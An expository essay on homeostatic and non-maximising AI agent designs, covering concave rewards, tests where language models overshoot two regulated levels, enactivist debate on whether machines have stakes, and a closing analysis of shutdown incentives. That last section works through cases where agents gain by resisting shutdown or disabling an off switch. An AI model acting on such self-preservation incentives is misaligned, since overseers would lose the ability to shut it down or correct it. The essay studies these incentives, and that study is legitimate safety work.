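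The guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution, and small risks add up. If each decision has a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a report from the SatisfIA project, adds that quantilizers still rely on an imperfect measure of what people want, and that choosing among complete plans soon becomes impractical. With two possible actions in each of 20 situations, an agent has more than a million plans to compare.

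The SatisfIA researchers instead give an agent a target for the expected value of some quantity. They contrast this with a satisficer that accepts any amount at or above the target, and so could still maximise. But they show that an expected value is a risky target, using the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could get the expected temperature right by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Pihlakas's formula rules this out. If each disaster would leave the temperature 10 degrees from the target, the gamble scores −100, even though the expected temperature is exactly on target.

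Their algorithm avoids such extremes by choosing intermediate actions. Many plans have the right expected result, so the agent can also choose among them for safety, for example by preferring those that change its surroundings least. A maximiser has less choice because usually only one plan, or very few, gives the highest possible score. Pihlakas's agent can also choose among plans when several are certain to reach the target. When the outcome is uncertain, it loses most of that choice because it must pick the plan with the smallest expected squared error, even if that plan involves a vault.

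### Training with concave rewards

The SatisfIA researchers want programmers to write the agent's decision rule by hand, so that a maximiser can't emerge during training. In a research agenda from December 2025, Pihlakas instead proposes training both reinforcement learners and language models on concave rewards, in which each further step towards a goal is worth less than the one before. For human needs, the reward rises until the target is reached and then falls. For things like money, which people can usefully collect in advance, it keeps rising but ever more slowly, like a logarithm.

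A logarithm also favours balance. Splitting 100 units equally between two such goals gives ln 50 + ln 50, or about 7.8, while a split of 99 and 1 gives about 4.6. A linear sum would be 100 in both cases. Needs usually outweigh money, since doubling any amount of money adds only about 0.7, less than the penalty for being 2 units short of a need. But because a logarithm has no maximum, an agent that has met every need still gains by earning more, so Pihlakas's claim about resting doesn't apply to it.

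The agenda lists several other dangers. A badly chosen target could be worse than no target, because the agent may damage other things while trying to reach it. People could exploit an agent that is too cooperative, and developers who build agents without limits might gain power over those who include limits.

Most of the evidence so far is about learning. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) found that agents learned a small test task called BreakableBottles faster with one concave function than with the previous best method. This suggests concave rewards don't necessarily slow training, but it doesn't show that a capable agent trained on them would avoid pursuing its goals too far.

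*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced eight main test environments, all simple grid worlds, to measure restraint more directly. They are meant to detect agents that collect too much of something they need in moderation, pursue one goal at the expense of others, ignore safety constraints or use up shared resources. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly, and early attempts to improve them by having agents imitate good behaviour were not enough to solve the tests. Pihlakas and colleagues have also found failures of balance in language models.

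A reader of the 2025 post proposed changing the training tasks as well as the reward. Developers usually train a language model on one problem at a time, which may teach it to pursue a single goal as far as it can. They could instead give it five different tasks and let it divide its time among them, which might teach it to move on when a task is going well enough. But if the developers simply added up the five scores, the model could do best by spending all its time on whichever task gave the most points.

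## How language models handle homeostatic tasks

Pihlakas's agenda would train language models to show restraint. Whether they need this training depends partly on how well existing models keep a variable near a target when told to. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small commercial models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both could usually hold one variable steady. With two variables, they often began well but then pushed one far past its target.

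### Regulating a number by text

In the one-variable task, a program gives the model the current level of a "homeostatic metric", and the model replies with the number of units of food it will consume. Each unit raises the level by 1. A random change then moves the level up or down, and the program returns the new level and a reward. Consuming earns a small reward, but a level outside a band around the target brings a larger penalty, so the model can't gain by overeating. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

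The model can't consume a negative amount, so if the level is too high, the model has to wait for the random changes, which average about −1 per step, to bring it down. A good player would therefore consume about one unit per step on average, and nothing while the level is high.

The two-variable task has two such levels, A and B, which both start at their target of 100. The model replies with two numbers and gets a separate reward for each level. The levels don't affect each other and food is unlimited, so the model could succeed by applying the one-variable rule to each level.

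The rewards are only text in a conversation and don't change the model's weights, so this is not homeostatic reinforcement learning. GPT-4o mini also doesn't depend on the level it regulates. No value can damage the model or shut it down, although the instructions place the level "inside the agent's body". In Yoshida's simulations, by contrast, an animal's run ended early when a nutrient left its viability range.

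In the single-variable task, both models kept the level close to its target in nearly every run and waited when it was too high. In the two-variable task, both sometimes drove one level far above its target, usually after a period of good control. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a level that had drifted from its target, and in one run this happened to both levels. In another run, Claude had the milder problem of consuming only 0 or 7 units at a time.

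### A run that reached nearly 11,000

The most extreme failure occurred in GPT-4o mini's sixth run. After seven steps, A was 4 above its target and B was 3 above, so the model should have consumed nothing, but it consumed 5 units for B. Three steps later B was 24 above its target, and by step 30 it was 301 above.

From step 31 the model consumed 15 units for B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. After each interruption it resumed the series where it had stopped, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once. B was then 10,984 above its target. The amounts from 15 to 325, in increments of 5, add up to 10,710, which accounts for nearly all of the excess. At an average fall of 1 per step, B would have taken about 11,000 steps of waiting to return to its target.

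Meanwhile, the model controlled A well. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, A stayed within 10 of its target after the trouble began. On the last step, A was 6 below its target, and the model consumed exactly 6 units for A and none for B.

From step 8 onwards in these printed steps, the model fed only A whenever A was below its target, and otherwise fed only B. It always fed at least one of them, which fits Pihlakas and Kuriakose's remark that the models seemed unable to wait when they had two levels to manage, although they had no trouble waiting with one. The model was still reading A's level correctly after 99 steps, which supports their view that it had not simply become incoherent.

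### Possible causes and ways to test them

One explanation is self-imitation. Language models are trained to predict how a text continues, and they readily pick up patterns from the conversation. As a model's own replies accumulate, it may continue their pattern instead of following its instructions. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this hypothesis. Pihlakas's *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that self-imitation may contribute to models' compliance in a version of Milgram's obedience experiment.

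The regular steps of 5 look like a number pattern, and other runs contain similar ones. In GPT-4o mini's fourth run, B was more than 200 too high when the model began to count down, consuming 10 units for B, then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The right amount was 0 throughout, and trying to maximize B would not explain the countdown either.

Another task let the model harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources. The rewards were concave, so an even split was best. GPT-4o mini started with 5 and 5, moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10, where it stayed. It finished with totals of 125 and 1,105, even though its instructions in this run included a hint that balance was beneficial. The hint generally helped but did not prevent every failure.

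Self-imitation is easy to test because every message gives the current levels, so the model doesn't need its earlier replies. An experimenter could delete the history and see whether the failures disappear. The opposite test would add a bad pattern to the history. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses conversations in which the user's instruction conflicts with a pattern in the assistant's prewritten replies. An experimenter could similarly insert ten rising doses and then report a level that is already too high.

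This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' good performance on the one-variable task, which also fills the conversation with their replies. The later abstract leaves this question open. The reply format might matter, since a model that has to write two numbers may treat each step as a choice of which level to feed. Asking for the two amounts in separate messages would test this.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that the models revert to maximising because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better. The sixth run seems to fit this explanation, but the countdown and the careful control of A do not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask what would happen if the model saw only the levels and no rewards. If it overate just as much, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation. An experimenter could also reverse the task, so that the levels drift upwards and the model can only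 lower them. A model inclined to maximise the levels would lower them too little, while one that continued a rising series of numbers would push a level far below its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also raise the possibility that models learn to neglect goals because developers train them on a plain sum of rewards instead of concave ones. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each kind of reward, and giving both the same tasks. The explanation fits the harvesting task better than the homeostatic one, where A and B are independent and each has its own penalty for excess. Even a plain sum of their rewards is therefore higher when both levels are in range.

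The last explanation is that a long, repetitive conversation gradually shifts the model's internal activity until it behaves erratically. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to stress or boredom in people, but warn against taking the comparison literally. To distinguish this explanation from self-imitation, one could give the model a history of 50 good replies produced by a simple program. The model should continue to reply well if self-imitation is the cause, but should still go wrong if repetition is the cause, because this conversation is just as long and monotonous.

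### How strong the evidence is

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's main omission is how often the models failed. They print excerpts from failed runs but give no aggregate scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and affect A in some runs and B in others. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Anyone can count them from the public raw logs, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three failures in ten, for instance, would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7% to 65%.

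The random changes also have a stated range of −5 to 3, but those in the printed results range from −7 to 5. Pihlakas and colleagues mention "occasional artificial deviations" in the simulation, which may explain the difference. The mismatch can't explain a level 11,000 above its target, and both ranges have a midpoint of −1. It matters more for the mild failures. In Claude's run with only 0s and 7s, B rose from 9 to 15 above its target while Claude was correctly consuming nothing for B.

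The study shows convincingly that these two models can fail in a strange and extreme way, but not how common the failure is. "Runaway optimiser" may also be the wrong name for a model that is continuing a series of numbers.

### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun these tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would still fail them. Engineers have begun to test language models as controllers of real equipment. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes trials in a physical greenhouse, some of which let the model consult past data or a prediction tool. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), models have to hold a temperature at a set point with a heater and a fan, in some cases with a penalty for using them. This task still involves only one regulated variable, and even the 2024 models could manage one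 variable in text.

The best recent evidence on self-imitation is from a trading simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models generally keep to their assigned goal better than older ones. The experimenters had an agent pursue one goal, then changed its instructions to the opposite goal and left its earlier messages in place. Many models were still influenced by the old messages, though the effect varied greatly between model families. In another test, newer models took over a run from GPT-4o mini, and more explicit instructions helped some of them return to the assigned goal. If the same holds for homeostatic tasks, a current model might avoid starting a runaway series but continue one it inherits.

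Some newer models also stay with one goal too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which the player picks one kind of sea animal and tries to fill a net with it, while the offers of each kind change. People tend to stick with their choice after another has become better. GPT-5 did so even more and filled fewer nets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people. This fixation is far milder than GPT-4o mini's in its sixth run, and the game has no penalty for collecting too much.

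### Trained agents in the grid worlds

In Pihlakas's grid-world tests, which preceded *BioBlue*, the agent also has to move around a map with 25 usable squares to find its food. It senses its own food level and loses points when that level is too low or too high. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps each, and repeated this 100 times. For comparison, he tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. He ran GPT-4o mini only once on each test to limit costs. The model had 400 steps to learn from rewards in the conversation, then 400 steps without them.

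These are the average scores on maps that changed between runs, with the best of the trained agents, which used DQN, in the third column:

| Test | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food level to regulate | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink levels to regulate | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
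| Food to share with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The trained agent was nearly perfect at finding food when more was always better, but did no better than an agent moving at random once it had to regulate its food level. GPT-4o mini showed the same contrast. It failed here with a single variable, though it could control one in the text-only task. It did much better at sharing food, a test with no penalty for overeating, so its difficulty may be with excess. However, the totals don't show whether an agent starved or overate, because they combine both penalties.

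When the map stayed the same in training and testing, the best score for regulating food rose only to −72.91. But these results don't show that reinforcement learners can't regulate themselves, because the grid-world agents may have had too little training or a reward that was hard to learn from. Yoshida's simulated animals balanced their nutrients with PPO, one of the algorithms that failed here, though with up to 150 times as much training.

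Pihlakas also warns that a good average can hide rare, severe failures. In some experiments, DQN agents did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. An agent that fails in these tests only loses points, because each test lasts 400 steps no matter how badly the agent eats. By contrast, the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) removes any agent whose energy reaches zero.

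## Does regulating internal variables give a system something at stake?

Removing a starved agent from a simulation sounds more like death than taking points off its score. In both cases, though, the agent fails because a programmer wrote a rule, and the programmer could change the rule without changing the agent. Enactivists, who trace the mind back to the way living things maintain themselves, think that this separates such agents from organisms. Their argument about stakes has two premises, and anyone who wants to extend it to machines needs a third:

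1. A system has stakes only if its existence depends on its own activity.
2. Organisms meet this condition.
3. A homeostatic agent meets it too, or could.

The first premise gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, so even if all three premises are true, they show only that this argument doesn't rule out a homeostatic agent having something at stake.

### Existence that depends on activity

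The first premise comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) retell his reply to the cyberneticists. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target by feedback. He argued that sensors and motors are not enough for purpose, because nothing between them is concerned about the outcome. A torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep running because "to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

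This dependence on its own activity makes an organism precarious. Froese and Ziemke infer that adding internal signals to a machine cannot give it concerns. They discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer interprets one of them as thirst, so saying that the robot wants a drink is at best a metaphor. The same criticism would apply to Yoshida's simulated animals, whose hunger consists of two of the 69 numbers that their network receives. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, had already written in 2003 that there is no sense "other than the figurative" in which a robot cares about what it is doing.

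Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that precariousness does not logically entail concern, and they ask readers to judge the step from one to the other by how coherent the resulting theory is. One can accept every fact about how a cell maintains itself and still deny that anything matters to the cell. But having something at stake in a thin sense requires only that the system itself has something to lose, whether or not it feels the loss.

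### How organisms meet the condition

In a living cell, a network of chemical reactions builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart, so neither lasts long without the other. The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela named this kind of self-production autopoiesis in the 1970s. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had earlier contrasted a newt, which grows its organs outwards from a single cell, with a pocket watch, whose parts a watchmaker makes first and then fits together.

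Jonas added that an organism constantly replaces its atoms, so it depends on a steady supply of them but not on any particular ones. A robot, by contrast, keeps the same parts and needs no supply to remain what it is. Froese and Ziemke write that a robot that has run out of energy is still the same system.

Frozen bacteria are a problem for this contrast. Bacteria can spend years in a laboratory freezer doing practically nothing without falling apart, and many start growing again once they thaw. The second premise still holds if it covers only bacteria at the temperatures where they normally live, but then precariousness depends partly on the surroundings, and a machine's surroundings could make it precarious too. An unmanned boat with a leaking hull, which sinks unless it keeps its own pump running, is precarious at sea but not in dry dock.

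Precariousness alone is also too broad a criterion. A hurricane lasts only as long as it keeps drawing energy from warm water, and few people think it has anything at stake. Di Paolo proposed a further condition, adaptivity, in 2005. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so it can't explain how one situation is worse than another for a cell that survives both. An adaptive system near the limits of its viability range distinguishes changes that move it toward those limits from changes that move it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. A hurricane weakens over cooler water but does nothing to return to warmer water. Froese and Ziemke treat both self-production and adaptivity as necessary for a perspective of one's own, but don't claim they are sufficient.

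### What a homeostatic reward supplies

Homeostatic reinforcement learning goes some way towards adaptivity, because it rewards an agent for turning back towards its set points.

Regulating internal variables doesn't make a system precarious, however. If the designer of the delivery robot, whose motor burns out above 90°C, enters a set point of 100°C by mistake, the robot earns reward by heating the motor until it fails. Conversely, a robot that earns reward only for delivering parcels depends on its battery just as much as a homeostatic one does. A robot's rewards match its needs only if its designer makes them match.

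Froese and Ziemke make a similar point about a hypothetical robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart had counted such a robot as cognitive because it meets a viability constraint. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary constraint that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the same criterion, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. The limits of −1 and 1 in Yoshida's simulation are arbitrary in the same way, because moving them would not affect how the animal's legs work.

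Recent authors disagree about the third premise. Man and Damasio wrote *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* to ask what might allow machines to care about what they do or think. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) already credits homeostatic agents with both a body and precariousness, which it treats as a condition that engineers can build in and inspect. By contrast, Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, recommends homeostatic rewards but holds that artificial systems have no "existential concern". The review proposes the reward

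reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

where the internal cost grows as variables such as energy and heat leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets how much this counts. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task may then be unable to make up for severe internal instability. The formula doesn't guarantee this. If a delivery brings a task reward of 100 and the resulting heat costs 10, the robot gains 90 by overheating. Its own working order has a price, and the designer sets the price by choosing λ.

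### Six systems compared

How near a system comes to being precarious depends on what it loses and on who or what can restore it.

| System | What it loses at failure | Source of the set point | Does it make the parts it regulates? | Does a reset undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing, though the room gets cold | Whoever turns the dial | No | It has no loss to undo |
| Simulated forager | The rest of its run | The programmer | No | Yes |
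| Robot with a real battery | The ability to act, and perhaps a motor | The designer, though the hardware sets the limits | No | Recharging does, but a burnt-out motor needs replacing |
| Self-damaging classifier | The ability to learn quickly | No fixed set point; the best learning rate depends on the data | No | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Self-repairing soft robot | Fluid, movement and eventually material | Its builders | No, but it can reseal them | Only in part, because the material wears out |
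| Bacterium | The organisation that keeps it alive | Natural selection | Yes, from nutrients | No |

When the simulated forager dies, the network that controls its body carries over into the next run, and training uses the death to improve the network's policy. Starvation during training is therefore useful to the agent if the agent is the network. If the agent is the simulated body, the program can immediately replace it with an identical one.

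Man and colleagues' classifier fails when its learning rate reaches zero, because its weights stop changing. This hurts its accuracy when the labels change but doesn't threaten its existence, since the network stays exactly as it is for as long as the file lasts. That is almost the opposite of the death of a cell, which falls apart when it stops working.

The robot with a battery has more to lose, because it can't move when the battery is flat. Whether it has also stopped existing depends on what the robot is. Froese and Ziemke identify it with its hardware, which is still there, but someone who identified it with its activity would say that it had stopped existing until somebody recharged it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the enactivist position, arguing that autopoiesis requires more than a robotic body with sensors and motors.

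A soft robot could come closer to having something at stake if its builders combined Krings and colleagues' artificial muscle with a learner rewarded for keeping the muscle intact. Each unrepaired cut would make further repair harder, so the robot's own actions would make its body last longer. It would still depend on people for power and new material. Schwitzgebel's imagined robot would depend on people less, but would still need them to send spare parts.

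Whether a system can be reset does not by itself settle whether it has something at stake. If doctors could restore people from backups, people would lose less by dying, but they would still lose something whenever a backup was missing or nobody used it. Resets matter mainly because they show whether a system maintains itself or depends on someone else to maintain it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the example of a language model that seems upset in a conversation. If someone deletes the chat history, no trace of the upset remains, whereas an animal carries the effects of a bad experience in its own body.

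### Why a low loss does not keep a model in existence

In machine learning, "loss" is the measure of error that training reduces. A low loss is unlike good health because it doesn't help the model last. A trained model is a file of weights, which doesn't decay faster when the model gives wrong answers and isn't repaired when it gives right ones.

A low loss protects the weights in one way. During training, large errors usually lead to large corrections, so weights that already give a low loss tend to change less. But only the training program changes the weights, so once someone stops it, they stay the same whether their loss is low or high.

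Even with a homeostatic reward, nothing happens to the weights of Yoshida's network when a nutrient runs low. To change that, an engineer has to connect the regulated variable to the machinery that regulates it.

The condition in the first premise can be easy to meet. Some computer memory loses its contents without power. If a robot kept its learned weights only in such memory, a flat battery would erase everything it had learned. Finding the charger in time would preserve the network that found it. This robot seems to meet the condition, at least for its learned skills, even if its designer rewarded it only for handling parcels. An enactivist could object that only the skills are precarious, since the hardware would survive and could learn again.

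### Scrambling what a system knows

Experiments can also test for dependence on activity. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on the information it has about its surroundings. The experimenter chooses a system, a length of time and a viability function, which measures the degree to which the system still exists at the end of that time. The experimenter then scrambles the connection between the system's internal state and its surroundings, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much viability falls. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this fall the value of the information.

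Moving a rock to a different field doesn't make it more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is about as strong an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter and remember where it is are more likely to die if moved to another forest. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if that information were scrambled.

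Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate a simple forager. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and walks towards it. It can eat food up to one place away. Knowing which of the five equally likely places holds the food amounts to 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat without moving if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to tell those three apart, and only 1.37 bits matter to its survival.

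When the experimenters scramble all the information, the agent walks towards a random place. Food in any of the middle three places is within reach at the start. The food is at one of the two ends 40% of the time, and is then out of reach unless the random target is on the same side, which also has a 40% chance. So 24% of the scrambled agents never get near their food.

The same test would be easy to run on Yoshida's simulated animals. An experimenter could give each animal the range-finder readings from a different arena. The readings would still look realistic but would no longer show where the animal's own food was, so it would eat only by accident, and few animals would be likely to survive a full run. A thermostat with scrambled readings would let the room get too hot or too cold, but the thermostat itself would last just as long. The measure therefore shows whether a system depends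 on what it regulates.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can't settle whether the forager has something at stake, because the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as existing. They usually define viability as negative entropy, which is high when a system reliably stays within a small set of states. This suits physical organisms, since very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are alive and a dead bacterium decays into the others. In a simulation, it can give absurd results. If the program moved every starved animal to a single "finished" state, the dead animals would have zero entropy while the survivors would be spread across the arena, so starvation would count as high viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own forager avoids this problem because they defined its death as a state with high entropy.

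They also consider using the probability that the system is still in its viability range. That gives a sensible answer for Yoshida's animals, but the programmer again chose the range. The same choice decides the result for the robot with a battery. If a flat battery counts as the end of the robot, scrambling its information about the charger's position is disastrous. If the robot counts as existing for as long as its hardware does, the scrambling makes almost no difference over a day.

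Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that it is less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because it applies to any physical system and a system can hardly achieve other goals without existing. They also hope that someone could derive it from how the system and its surroundings behave.

The measure also doesn't show whose activity keeps the system going. If someone scrambles a printed railway timetable so that it no longer matches the trains, passengers will complain and the staff will throw it away. By this test, the timetable's information has value for its survival, though the timetable does nothing to survive. The same is true of a commercial language model that its company will delete if customers stop finding it accurate. Its low loss does help keep it in existence, but only because people choose to keep it.

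### Objections and the enactivists' replies

Enactivists don't require a system to have chosen its set points, and organisms didn't choose theirs. Natural selection fixed the limits within which a bacterium can live, much as Yoshida fixed the limits of −1 and 1. On Froese and Ziemke's account, one can recognise an autopoietic system from how it works now, without knowing its history, so a cell designed in a laboratory would have stakes if a natural one does. Enactivists would say that a bacterium's limits follow from what it needs to go on existing, while a programmer can change the forager's limits by editing a line of code.

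This answer works well for the forager but poorly for the robot. The motor's 90°C limit follows from its materials, just as a bacterium's limits follow from its chemistry, and changing the program won't raise it. To exclude the robot, enactivists have to rely on the fact that it doesn't make its own motor.

A functionalist will ask why it should matter that a robot doesn't make its own parts, if it can detect damage, obtain a new motor and fit it. Making one's own parts is also a matter of degree, since people can't make vitamin C and have to eat it. Some enactivists have moved towards this position. Varela extended his account of autonomy to immune systems and even societies, which don't produce themselves in the way a cell does. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to achieve "being by doing", and require only that an artificial system generate its own identity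 "at some level of description". *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines behavioural autonomy as the homeostatic maintenance of essential variables, decoupled from the metabolism that builds the body. If the underlying metabolism is unnecessary, this definition comes close to describing Yoshida's animals.

The phrase "at some level of description" may also cover simulated cells. A simulated cell is a pattern in a program that disappears if the processes composing it stop regenerating it, so it is precarious within the simulation. Many bacteria can be frozen without harm, so it seems a weak objection that pausing the program does not harm the cell. Froese and Ziemke would probably answer that a model is meant to explain a phenomenon, not to reproduce it.

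The most serious objection is that the first premise may be false. Parents die for their children, and people care what happens to a forest after their own death. A woman whom nothing could kill or injure would presumably still be upset when her friends died, so she would have something to lose even though her existence didn't depend on her activity.

Enactivists can reply that the premise is about where caring comes from, not what people care about. The imaginary woman seems to care because we imagine her as a person, and people acquired their concerns as precarious living things. Caring may have begun this way on Earth, but that doesn't show that it couldn't begin in another way.

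Researchers can also look for precariousness beyond the body. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might be higher forms of autonomous identity. A habit tends to disappear when its owner stops practising it, so a way of life can be at risk even when the body is safe. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, locate success and failure in how well an agent's goals and skills fit together. In their example, an infant who has found a toy several times in one place keeps reaching there even after seeing someone hide it in another. The error doesn't threaten the infant's life, but it conflicts with the infant's own goal of getting the toy.

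These replies make the theory more plausible about people, but they also take away the special status of homeostatic variables. A neural network that keeps learning often overwrites skills it no longer practises, so its skills are precarious much as habits are, even if it only sorts photographs and has no drive. Enactivists who deny that such a network has anything at stake can insist that a habit counts only if it belongs to a precarious body, but they then need another answer to the case of the woman who can't be harmed. Anyone who accepts that the network has something at stake should look for a machine's stakes in its goals and habits as well as in regulated variables such as battery charge.

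## Self-preservation as a built-in goal: what it does to safety

A machine built to preserve itself may resist people who want to switch it off. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio propose self-preservation as the "meta-goal" of an intelligent agent. They cite Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which treats the same tendency as a danger and argues that advanced AI of any design will try to protect itself unless its designers explicitly counteract this. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency of this kind, not the number that measures unmet needs in homeostatic reinforcement learning.

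Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that values playing chess. It can't play once it is turned off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to stop anyone from turning it off, even if nobody programmed it to value its survival. He also expects it to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarks that very smart people still dispute this logic, though his nine-year-old nephew follows it easily.

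The chess robot protects itself only when doing so serves its goal. If its goal is for people to see as much good chess as possible, it has a reason to make way for a stronger robot. If its only task is to finish one game, it has little reason to keep running afterwards. An agent whose goal is its own preservation would resist being replaced or shut down in these cases. But it may have less reason to copy itself. A homeostatic robot's drive depends on its own battery, and a copy with a separate battery does nothing to charge it, though a copy that worked as the robot's helper might.

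### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of Omohundro's claim for agents that always choose the best policy in a finite environment. They represented shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, and asked how many reward functions make it best to avoid that state.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in a workshop, at a charger or in the off state. The three options give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, which can be assigned in six ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward settles where the reward is 3, which is the off state in only two of the six assignments. If there were 99 other places to settle and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

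Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen permanently, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's actual score.

The theorems count reward functions but don't establish how likely a designer is to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the approach to agents that don't choose optimally, which makes it more relevant to trained systems.

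Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to retire an agent. But if a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

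Homeostatic rewards also show how little one can infer about a particular design from the count. A deviation penalty is never above 0, so if the off state has a reward of 0, no other state is better. Swapping the rewards of the off state and a hungry state would give a reward function that favours staying on, and both functions are included in the theorem's count. But a designer who wanted a well-fed robot would have no reason to use the swapped version. With the drive-reduction reward, rises and falls in drive cancel out over a long run, so the average reward approaches zero whatever the agent does, and an agent that maximised this average would be indifferent to shutdown.

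### When a homeostatic agent gains by dying

An agent that discounts the future is not always indifferent. Suppose its drive stays at d and the run ends when it dies, with no reward afterwards. Under a deviation penalty, living on forever gives

−(d + γd + γ²d + …) = −d/(1 − γ)

and dying after T steps gives

−d(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With d = 2 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 20 if the agent lives on, about 8.2 if it dies after five steps, and zero if it dies at once. An agent that would face any future deviation therefore does better by dying immediately, even if it could recover.

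The drive-reduction reward is different. For a run that ends after T steps, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

The last term equals what the agent would lose by staying at D_T forever, since (1 − γ)(γ^(T−1) + γ^T + …) = γ^(T−1). Dying therefore gives the same return as living on with a drive that never changes. For example, an agent that stays alive at a drive of 2 gets a reward of 2 − 2 = 0 at every step, and dying at that drive also gives 0, so the agent is indifferent between the two.

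Whether such an agent gains by avoiding shutdown therefore depends on the rewards it can expect. Suppose a delivery robot has a drive of 9 and will reach its set point on the third step from now. If someone switches it off now, it loses a discounted reward of 0.81 × 9, or about 7.3. Suppose instead that it has just charged, so its drive is 0 and will then alternate between 1 and 0. Its future rewards are −1, 1, −1 and so on, with a discounted total of about −0.53. The robot therefore gains by avoiding shutdown on the way to the charger but loses slightly by avoiding it afterwards.

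### Death penalties and the rules for ending a run

A designer can discourage dying by adding a penalty for death. Under a deviation penalty, the penalty for death must exceed d/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the example above and 200 if γ is 0.99. Under the drive-reduction reward, any penalty for death makes living on at a constant drive better than dying.

A penalty for death large enough to keep a hungry agent going also makes a healthy one protect itself. If the penalty is 200, an agent at its set point gains 2 in expected reward by removing an immediate 1% risk of death. If the program treats shutdown as death, disabling the off switch is one way to remove that risk. The designer could exempt the off switch from the penalty, but then an agent that was about to starve would gain by pressing it. That would be useful in a robot whose motor was about to burn out. But if the agent is also penalized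 for deviating from its set point, it could use the switch to escape ordinary hunger.

Another option is to let the penalty continue after death. If a dead agent has a drive of 9 and the program penalizes it forever, the total penalty for dying is 90, so living on at a drive of 2 is better. But if the program restarts a dead agent at its set point and counts later rewards towards the same total, the agent can relieve its hunger by dying. Treating each run as separate avoids this, but leaves the original incentive to die under a deviation penalty.

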